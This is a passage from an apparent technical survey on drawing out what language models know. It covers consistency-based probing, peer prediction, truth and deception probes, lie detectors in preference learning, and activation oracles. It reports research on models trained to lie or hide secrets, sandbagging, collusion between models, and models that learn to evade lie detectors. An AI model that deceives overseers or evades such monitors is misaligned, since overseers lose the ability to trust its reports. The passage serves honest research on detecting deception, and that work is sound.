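Proponents have two main replies. The first is that the method doesn't have to work for arbitrarily capable models. Burns and colleagues want to align the first model that can do alignment research, which they assume will be only moderately superhuman, and then have it work on aligning stronger ones. They suggest that the gap between supervisor and model might then be at most a factor of 10,000 in computing power, which is within the range they tested. Their plan assumes that people can tell whether the model's research is good, but people already struggle with that kind of judgment.

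The other reply is to use better labels as well. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a blog post about the same research, suggests training a model to extend the concept of truth from questions people can answer to questions they can't. Assistants or debates would help people answer more questions, so the model wouldn't have to generalise as far.

Burns and colleagues also look for signs of success that can be checked without knowing the correct answers. A good student should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, and its answers should be consistent. One of the Claude agents' methods rewarded the student for a form of consistency, reaching the same confident verdict when the two chat replies appeared in the opposite order. The method achieved a PGR of 0.93.

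## Using consistency in place of labels

A search for consistent answers could also work without a supervisor. True statements don't contradict each other. If the diamond is in the vault, it can't also be in a robber's van. A coherent model's beliefs should be consistent in the same way, so someone who searched its activations for a yes-or-no property with this structure might find the model's own view of what is true. The search would use no human labels, so there would be no human mistakes to copy, and the method would be the same for questions people can't answer.

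### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a method called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts is true and the other is false, and nobody has to know which. They run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each.

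The most obvious difference between the two recordings is that one comes from a text ending in "Yes" and the other from a text ending in "No". To remove it, the researchers average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each text's activations, then do the same for the "No" texts. They hope that most of the remaining difference within each pair relates to truth.

They then train a probe to convert activations into a probability that the text is true. Call this probability p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe, but not the model, to minimise the average over all questions of

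(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this term by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards 0.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04. The table compares this pair with others.

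| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer the question, the researchers average p₊ and 1 − p₋. For the first pair this gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

The last row has the same loss as the first but gives the opposite answer, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave higher accuracy, which requires knowing some answers. They suggest that sentences containing "and" could identify the true end instead. Joining a true sentence to a false one with "and" produces a false sentence, so the end of the scale where it lands must be the false end.

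Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The gain over the models' own answers is modest, but it was surprising that a method without labels worked this well.

Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce more wrong answers. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%. Most of the other models barely changed, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect to wrong ones, so the unfamiliar format may simply have made UnifiedQA less accurate. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that UnifiedQA represented the right answers internally while outputting wrong ones.

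### Other things that are consistent

In the hidden theft example, a CCS probe for the model's belief might give 0.02 to "Yes, the diamond is there" and 0.98 to "No". A probe for what an overseer would conclude might give 0.98 and 0.02 to the same answers. Both have a loss of 0.0004, because overseers, like the model, don't believe both a sentence and its opposite.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any way of sorting questions into two groups, a probe has zero loss if it gives 1 and 0 to every pair in one group and 0 and 1 to every pair in the other. The groups could be questions with an odd number of letters and questions with an even number. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a simple probe could separate the groups. In practice, what the probe learns depends on *salience*,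 meaning how prominently the model represents each feature.

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews and added the word "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, at random. CCS could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. (They may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the text.)

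Another experiment came closer to a human simulator. Alice gave no opinion on the question being asked, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, but were accurate on other topics. However, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce this result on three other models.

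CCS may work for some reason other than consistency. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, to find the direction in which the paired activations differ most. PCA doesn't use consistency, yet it scored 70.1%, about one point below CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than expected from their accuracies alone.

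Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractions such as random words added to the prompts. They grouped similar pairs of texts and subtracted each group's averages instead of those of the whole set. On prompts with random words, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on labels. They acknowledge that the method doesn't help distinguish what a model knows from what it is simulating.

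Burns anticipated the problem of human opinion and expected it to be manageable, because a model would probably represent only a few things that behave like truth, such as its own belief and what a person would say. Researchers could find all of these and use a few extra facts to pick out the model's own belief. For example, on questions that are too hard for people, a feature for human opinion should hover around 50%, while the model's own belief could be confident. Ten yes-or-no facts would be enough to narrow even 1,024 candidates down to one.

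Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs may be fairly consistent. The test with hard questions also fails in the SmartVault. People who watch the hacked footage are confident that the diamond is safe, so the feature for human opinion would indicate just as much confidence as the feature for the model's belief.

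### Labels that predict one another

CCS checks only whether each answer is consistent with its opposite. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for answers that fit together across a whole set of questions. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), chooses the set of labels with the highest

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

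where α sets the balance between the two parts. To measure mutual predictability, the researchers show the model every labelled example except one and record the log of the probability it gives to the missing label. They repeat this for each example and add up the results. If the labels separate correct mathematical solutions from incorrect ones, a model that can recognise correct mathematics should be able to predict each label from the others. Random labels have no such pattern.

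The labels would also be easy to predict if they were all "true", so the score includes a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked true.

With 2,560 examples there are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all. ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, has the model label it in light of the others, repairs any contradictions and recalculates the score. If the score rises, the change stays. If the score falls by Δ, the change stays with probability

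e^(−Δ/T),

where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by five points has a 61% chance of staying at the first step and about a 2% chance after a thousand steps. The search can therefore escape a bad start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy was only moderately lower.

The researchers then train the model on the labels it produced. The table compares the results with those from CCS and from training on external labels.

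| Task | Supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Recognising true answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not tested |

In the third row, the supplied labels came from individual crowdworkers. In the other rows they were the benchmark's correct answers, and ICM nearly matched them.

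The blog post task is the most relevant to hidden knowledge. People chose the right author only about 60% of the time, so a method that had found the annotators' opinion would have scored about 60% instead of 80%. The misconceptions task is also encouraging, because the labels mostly didn't follow popular mistakes. But many bloggers mention their gender and many web pages correct common myths, so a model can learn about both subjects from text, which it couldn't do for a theft that nobody has noticed.

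Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The method labelled 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then trained the assistant against that reward model. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from one of Anthropic's own reward models, so they measure how highly that model rated the replies and don't test whether the assistant reported what it knew.

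Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a deliberately arbitrary preference. They imagined someone who likes poems that mention the sun, and had ICM label which of two poems was "better". It did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. ICM could fail on truth in the same way. If the model associates "correct" more strongly with what experts would accept than with what is true, ICM will probably label claims by what experts would accept.

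Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the missing supervision is already in the pretrained model, in what it learned from its training text about which answers go together. They prove a guarantee on accuracy that is strongest when what the model learned closely matches the process that generates the right answers. Such a match is plausible for school mathematics, but less so for facts that the training text omits or gets wrong.

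### Stress tests

Benchmarks like these may make methods without labels look better than they are. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that in most of these benchmarks, no feature is more salient than truth, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. The paper introduces datasets without these advantages.

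They tested CCS, PCA and a relative of ICM that needs less compute, in which the model labels examples, then relabels them over several rounds using the earlier labels as a guide. They also tested a probe trained on easy, labelled comparisons of numbers. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

In one test, the prompt contained two solutions to a maths problem and, as a *salient distraction*, a mention that a professor had given the answer in one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The professor's opinion was probably the most salient of the three distractions. Its larger effect is worrying because it is also the distraction most like an overseer's opinion.

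The methods' labels also tended not to follow the prompt. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, every method except some combinations of PCA probes produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. When they asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except the relative of ICM produced labels that matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness.

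*Unbalanced data* matters because serious failures are usually rare. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They scored each method by how often it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons, which used none of those examples, scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

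For CCS, part of the problem comes from subtracting averages. If every claim in the training set is correct, every text ending in "Yes" is true and every text ending in "No" is false. Subtracting the average difference between them can then also remove the difference between true and false. As expected, CCS and PCA got worse when all the maths solutions in training were correct. The same argument applies when all the solutions are wrong, but in that case they did as well as usual, or better.

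For *questions without answers*, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political statements, such as the claim that the law should treat gun ownership as basic to individual freedom. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political statements scores near the middle. Their measure of this is

½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores.

This measure is 50% if the two kinds of question have identical scores and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster around the middle. Every method without labels for the task was below 60% on it, even though some were good at ranking the maths solutions. So a high score from one of these methods doesn't show that the model knows the answer, or that the question has one.

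The "two hopes" in the title are ways to repair these methods. One is to train a probe on both the consistency of answers to hard questions and the correct answers to easy ones, so that the easy answers rule out irrelevant features. The other is to combine 128 or 256 probes, in case some of them track truth even if the most salient feature is something else. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably.

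Canavan and colleagues admit that some of their datasets are artificial, and they didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, as ICM's final step does. They worry most that failures could go unnoticed. Someone looking for crimes that humans would miss has no correct answers to check the results against, and a method that had found political leaning instead would still produce confident, consistent answers.

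### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* compares answers from several models instead of looking for agreement within one. Economists developed it to get honest answers from people when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A small model, called the expert, predicts what one model will answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The second model's reward is

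log Pr(first model's answer | second model's answer) − log Pr(first model's answer).

If reading the second answer raises the expert's probability from 20% to 50%, the reward is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers the probability to 10%, the reward is about −0.69. Every model takes both roles, so each is rewarded for being informative.

This differs from simply rewarding agreement, because a model that solves a tricky problem can often show the expert where others will go wrong, while a model that hasn't solved it can't do the same for a better model. Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem that if all the models and experts start with the same probabilities for which answers occur together, honest answers are an *equilibrium*, meaning that no model gains by changing its strategy alone. No other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. They also prove an approximate version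 for models that start with different probabilities, provided there are many models and many experts.

In the main experiment, training Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers made it much less accurate. Then training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring was about a sixtieth of its size. Using a much larger model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

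A weak expert can be an advantage. If it can't solve the problem itself, it has to rely on the other model's answer, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more than it would a stronger expert's, and receives a lower reward. In one comparison, the scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness when the expert had half a billion parameters, and −0.16 when it had seven billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers. This requires some labels, and an expert that does well on those questions may not do well on others.

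The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject, from about 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The theorems apply only when a deceptive model does not collude with others. In an experiment with four copies of Llama and a seven-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. The method worked better with a smaller expert. Qiu and colleagues call collusion a challenging open problem.

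Models might give the same misleading answers without colluding, however, if they have all learned what people tend to believe. Suppose each model has its own opinion on a set of yes-or-no questions, and any two models' opinions agree 80% of the time. They also know what an overseer would say, and agree about that 99% of the time. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the expert knows these rates, the average rewards are:

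| What every model reports | Agreement between models | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Its own opinion | 80% | 0.19 |
| What an overseer would say | 99% | 0.64 |

Reporting the overseer's view earns more than three times the reward. It is also stable, because a model that switched to its own opinion would usually make the others' answers harder to predict. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes each model has one personal answer to report or distort and doesn't allow for a second answer that all the models can work out.

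In the SmartVault, models trained on the same human writing could agree almost perfectly that an overseer would call the diamond safe, yet disagree about whether someone had hacked the camera. Adding more models would average out their individual quirks, but not what they have all learned about human opinion.

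## Truth probes and lie detectors

Searching for consistent answers can lead to shared human opinion, because no labels show which consistent view is the right one. A supervised probe does use labels. Researchers collect statements they have checked, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy", run the model on each one, and record the activations at one of its layers (the successive stages in which it processes text). They then look for a weighted sum of the activations that is high for true statements and low for false ones:

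p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where a is the list of activations, w is a list with a weight for each of them, and b is a constant. A simpler method sets each weight to a difference between averages. If one activation averages 0.8 on true statements and 0.3 on false ones, its weight is 0.5. To read a new statement, researchers run the model on it and calculate the same sum, which costs almost nothing.

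The model takes "Paris is in France" to be true, most people would agree with it, and a model that asserts it probably isn't trying to mislead anyone. A probe could do well in training by tracking any of these three properties. In the SmartVault example, they don't all hold when a reporter states "The diamond is on its pedestal" after the hidden theft.

| Why the reporter states it | What the model believes | What people would say | Intention to deceive |
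|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts what an overseer would conclude | False | True | No |
| It is hiding the theft on purpose | False | True | Yes |

A probe for the model's belief would expose both reporters. A probe for human opinion would expose neither, and one for deceptive intent would miss the plain human simulator, which can work without any intent to deceive.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

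Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe can recover an answer that a model knows but doesn't give. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls "23 + 14 = 47" true. In geography, Bob thinks the largest city in a region is its capital. They trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

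The main test imitates an overseer who can label only simple cases in which the model is truthful. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, then used them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one (its AUROC), so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the increase in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

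In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either. When Bob's name appeared, probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer whose score above chance is at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer scores 0.90 and chance is 0.50, that is the first layer to reach 0.88.

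They also built an anomaly detector that needs no labelled examples of untruthful behaviour. It compares the probes' readings across all layers with their usual pattern on Alice's easy questions, which is a simple version of what the Alignment Research Center hoped for. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a ranking score of about 0.95. It did worst on the subjects where the model's answers for Bob and Alice differed least, so it probably wasn't just detecting Bob's name.

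These results are encouraging, but Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, and the models had learned them through a small add-on to their weights. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76%. More importantly, a competent person could have answered every question, so a probe for what such a person would say would have scored as well as a probe for what the model believed.

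### The diamond in code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest experimental copy of the camera problem. The vault is a list in a short Python program, and it starts with a diamond in it. A "robber" and a "protector" each run a few lines of code that may change the list. Three measurements then check for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in the vault's printed description. Some programs remove the diamond but still make all three measurements come out positive.

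A model learns to predict the measurements, as the SmartVault's predictor learns to predict the film. The training set has 5,000 trusted examples, simple enough that the measurements are always accurate, and 20,000 untrusted ones. About 10% of the untrusted examples are fake successes, but the methods have no labels showing which. As in the original problem, a probe trained only on the trusted examples could learn to predict either whether the diamond is there or whether the measurements will report that it is.

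One of the methods trains a probe to recognise partial failures. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues hoped the probe would also react when all three measurements were wrong. They tested this and other methods on four tasks.

| Task | A fake success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in code | The diamond is gone, but all three measurements indicate that it is there | Four methods beat the simple baselines, but none matched a probe trained on the true answers |
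| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The AI fools its auditor | The partial-failure probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Other edits imitate the effects of the edit in question | The partial-failure probe beat the baselines but fell well short of one trained on the true answers |
| Checking programs | A wrong program passes all its tests | No method clearly improved on the baselines |

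In the stories, some probes trained on the trusted examples ranked fake successes above real ones. The new methods did worse than the baselines at checking programs, the task most like a problem developers already face, largely because the models weren't good at predicting the test results or the true answers.

The partial-failure method also needs examples of tampering that fools some sensors but not others. If a planner always fooled every sensor, the sensors would never disagree, and the method would have nothing to learn from. Mallen and colleagues also point out that nobody taught these models the true answers, so a probe might fail because the model didn't know them.

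### From truth probes to deception probes

Most later work trains probes on honest and deceptive answers instead of true and false statements. A common definition of a lie is a statement the model believes is false, which excludes honest mistakes.

Deception probes usually work well on the kind of lie they were trained on and much less well on others. In *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B had an average ranking score of 0.983 on the dataset used to train them and 0.732 on five others, and some did worse than guessing. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found much the same for whole models trained as detectors, which scored 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie and 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

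Different lies may have something in common that probes can detect. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies ranked lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, though the models were small and were told to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes designed for 16 kinds of deception. The probe designed for a given kind was among the three best at detecting it for only eight of the 16, partly because many probes detected the same kinds well. The paper suggests that the probes pick up a shared signal of deceptive intent.

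Detectors can also succeed for irrelevant reasons. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a text-based detector for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It had learned to recognise which model was writing, so it caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models but only 2% when it compared text from the same model.

Al Zami and colleagues found a similar problem with the sentence "I do not know the answer", which is a lie only if the model knows. In a test where most of the lies were false denials, one of their detectors flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, because it was reacting to the wording. They built another detector by placing the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. When the lie and the honest answer were worded identically, this detector had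 a ranking score of 0.79 on Llama, while 97.5% of randomly chosen directions in the activations scored below about 0.73. It also worked on Mistral, barely worked on Qwen, and failed on a small test with Gemma. This is modest evidence that a probe can sometimes detect what a model knows independently of what it says.

### False alarms and trained liars

A probe with a good ranking score can still be a poor lie detector, because someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an answer. In one test by Al Zami and colleagues, a probe had a ranking score of 0.936, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, it caught none of the 139 lies. Even when they set the threshold separately for each dataset to flag 1% of its honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four models.

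Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers and 100 of them are lies. A detector that catches 47% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers would flag 1,046 answers, 999 of them honest. The flags could still be useful for deciding which answers to check, but a flag would be poor evidence that any particular answer was a lie.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a mistake in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%.

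Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then tested four detectors on 31 models with two billion to a trillion parameters. When they told the models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. They also trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One believed the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The table shows median accuracy, with lies and honest answers weighted equally, so 50% is chance.

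| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% |

A separate model that read the suspect models' written reasoning was right 82% of the time. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret, which gave that method an advantage.

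Cooney and colleagues made this choice because a model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it, or might produce the words by reflex, and in neither case would it be lying. They found little evidence that most of the models trained to lie in earlier studies held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. But establishing what a model secretly believes is itself a kind of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that researchers already have some way to detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other checks.

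According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, 19 teams spent a month in 2026 competing to build the best lie detector. Al Zami and colleagues estimate that an ordinary supervised probe would have ranked fifth of 30 entries on the eight datasets they could use, with an average ranking score of 0.78.

### Sending suspicious answers for closer review

Overseers could still use a fallible detector to decide which answers to check closely. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a method they call *scalable oversight via lie detectors*, or SOLiD. Experts label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive to train a probe, which then screens a much larger set. Answers the probe flags as suspicious go to an expert, and the rest go to a cheaper reviewer who is easier to fool. These judgments are used to train a reward model,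 which is then used to train the chatbot.

In the experiments, fixed rules stood in for the reviewers. A lie that escaped the detector earned 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. When the reviewers compared a truthful answer with a lie,

chance of preferring the truth = e^(reward for truth) / (e^(reward for truth) + e^(reward for lie)).

They preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12% of the time. If the detector catches 90% of lies, the average reward for a lie is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7, much lower than the reward for the truth. But an undetected lie still gets a higher reward than the truth, so training can produce either honesty or *evasion*, in which the model keeps lying but the detector no longer catches it.

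Cundy and Gleave tested this on a dataset of about 65,000 conversations in which the model has been given some awkward fact. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. They found that three things decided the outcome:

- **The detector's sensitivity.** With reinforcement learning, detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies led to models that lied in over 85% of their answers. Detectors that caught more than 90% generally led to honest models.
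- **Room to explore.** Training on a fixed set of answer pairs kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors. Reinforcement learning has the model try out its own answers, which gives it more chances to discover what earns a reward.
- **Closeness to the starting model.** Developers can penalise a model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough penalty reduced deception to almost nothing.

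Cundy and Gleave worked mainly with a model of eight billion parameters. In June 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published a larger study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). It covered five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The researchers set the detectors to catch between 60% and 99% of lies, and kept drift roughly equal to compare models of different sizes.

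With detectors that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected after training fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. For Llama, this decline with model size was robust when detectors caught at least 80% of lies. With less sensitive detectors, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap reviewer's preference for undetected lies, but the larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, which outweighed that effect.

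The detectors also needed the right kind of training data. The table gives Hollinsworth and colleagues' figures for how many honest answers the detectors wrongly flagged when set to catch 90% of lies.

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of conversation | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

If half of all honest answers go to an expert, the method saves little money. A cheaper version rejects every flagged answer, so it needs experts only to label the detector's training examples. It worked about as well in these experiments.

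Every lie in both studies contradicted something in the conversation, so anyone who read the conversation could catch it. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor reading the text would do better than a probe in this setting. The studies show how a detector affects training, but they didn't test whether the detector can find knowledge that only the model has.

### If nobody can label the lies

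SOLiD relies on experts who know which answers are lies, at least in the detector's training examples. In the SmartVault, people can label only the thefts they eventually discover. For those thefts, the model's belief matches what a well-informed person would say, so a probe can learn to detect either. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues does not rule out methods that read a model's internals, but a probe's labels have the same ambiguity that led to the theorem.

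Developers can reduce the ambiguity by including popular misconceptions in the data, such as the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains. A probe for common opinion would get these wrong, though a probe for expert opinion wouldn't. Forecasts might help more, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes the prediction, and the label comes from what later happens. If the model forecasts better than people do, a probe for its belief should be more accurate than a probe for human opinion. The results from Mallen and colleagues are also somewhat encouraging, since Bob's opinions mostly didn't affect their probes even though the models had learned to express those opinions. None of this shows that a probe would correctly read the model's belief about a theft that nobody ever discovers.

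A separate objection applies even to a probe that starts out accurate. Its readings are informative partly because the model hasn't been rewarded for affecting them. Once the readings influence training, training favours anything that leads to good readings, whether or not it makes the model honest, so a good reading becomes weaker evidence of honesty.

SOLiD limits this pressure by using the detector only to label answers, not to score the model directly during reinforcement learning. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the model still has an incentive to tell undetected lies, and they recommend additional monitoring that isn't used in training. In one of their evasive models, the detector still gave many of the lies more suspicious scores than honest answers, so a stricter threshold would have caught some of them but raised more false alarms. A second detector kept out of training would provide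 better evidence, as long as developers don't retrain the model until it passes.

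## Translating a model's internal activity into text

A probe answers one question, and developers have to think of that question and label examples before they can train it. A 2024 paper, *LatentQA*, proposed instead using a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers open-ended questions about them in ordinary language. Someone investigating the SmartVault could then ask what has happened to the camera without first training a probe for tampering.

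### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each question mark, the researchers add one recorded vector (the list of activations for one token at one layer):

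h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where h is the oracle's own vector at that point, v is the recorded one, and ‖ ‖ means length. The scaling makes the two equally long, so the oracle can read vectors of any size.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the other model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after those whose activations it had received, a task that requires no labels.

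The researchers then tested the oracles on models with knowledge that did not appear in the text. Twenty models hinted at a secret word without stating it. Another followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The researchers also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracles the activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracles had not previously received activations from any of these retrained models.

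| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The secret word | 21% | 4% (best earlier method using internals) |
| The encoded instruction | 59% | 52% (best earlier method using internals) |
| A fact about an invented person | About 14% | About 5% (the same model without oracle training) |

The last row covers three openly available models, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The retrained models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of this information. Simpler methods remain competitive. On one of three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than the best method that used only the model's text. Because nobody had trained the oracles to express uncertainty, they often guessed.

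An oracle can also answer well without finding anything the model has worked out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader could. In the SmartVault, such an oracle would recover the film and report what a viewer would conclude, which makes it a human simulator. Most of its training would not discourage this, because people can work out the answers from the text. The invented people are a better test because the text gave only a name. On that test, the open models' oracles were right about one time in seven.

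### Rebuilding the activations

*Natural language autoencoders* don't need labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. The score is

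1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the average vector).

The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 means the descriptions are no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

The reconstructor's target is the original vector, which the researchers have already recorded, so nobody has to judge whether a description is true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the method was designed this way because researchers don't know what an activation encodes and so can't grade the description directly.

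This could help with the hidden theft. Suppose the verbaliser describes the predictor's activations as "a diamond on its pedestal on a quiet night". The reconstructor would produce activations suited to a quiet night. If the predictor represents the tampering, adding "someone has replaced the camera's picture" should bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original, so the fuller description would score higher even though no overseer knew about the tampering.

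How much mentioning the tampering raises the score depends on how much of the vector concerns the tampering. If the tampering accounts for 1% of the variance, mentioning it adds only about 0.01, and an autoencoder that scores 0.7 could leave it out.

### Checking a description of a rhyme

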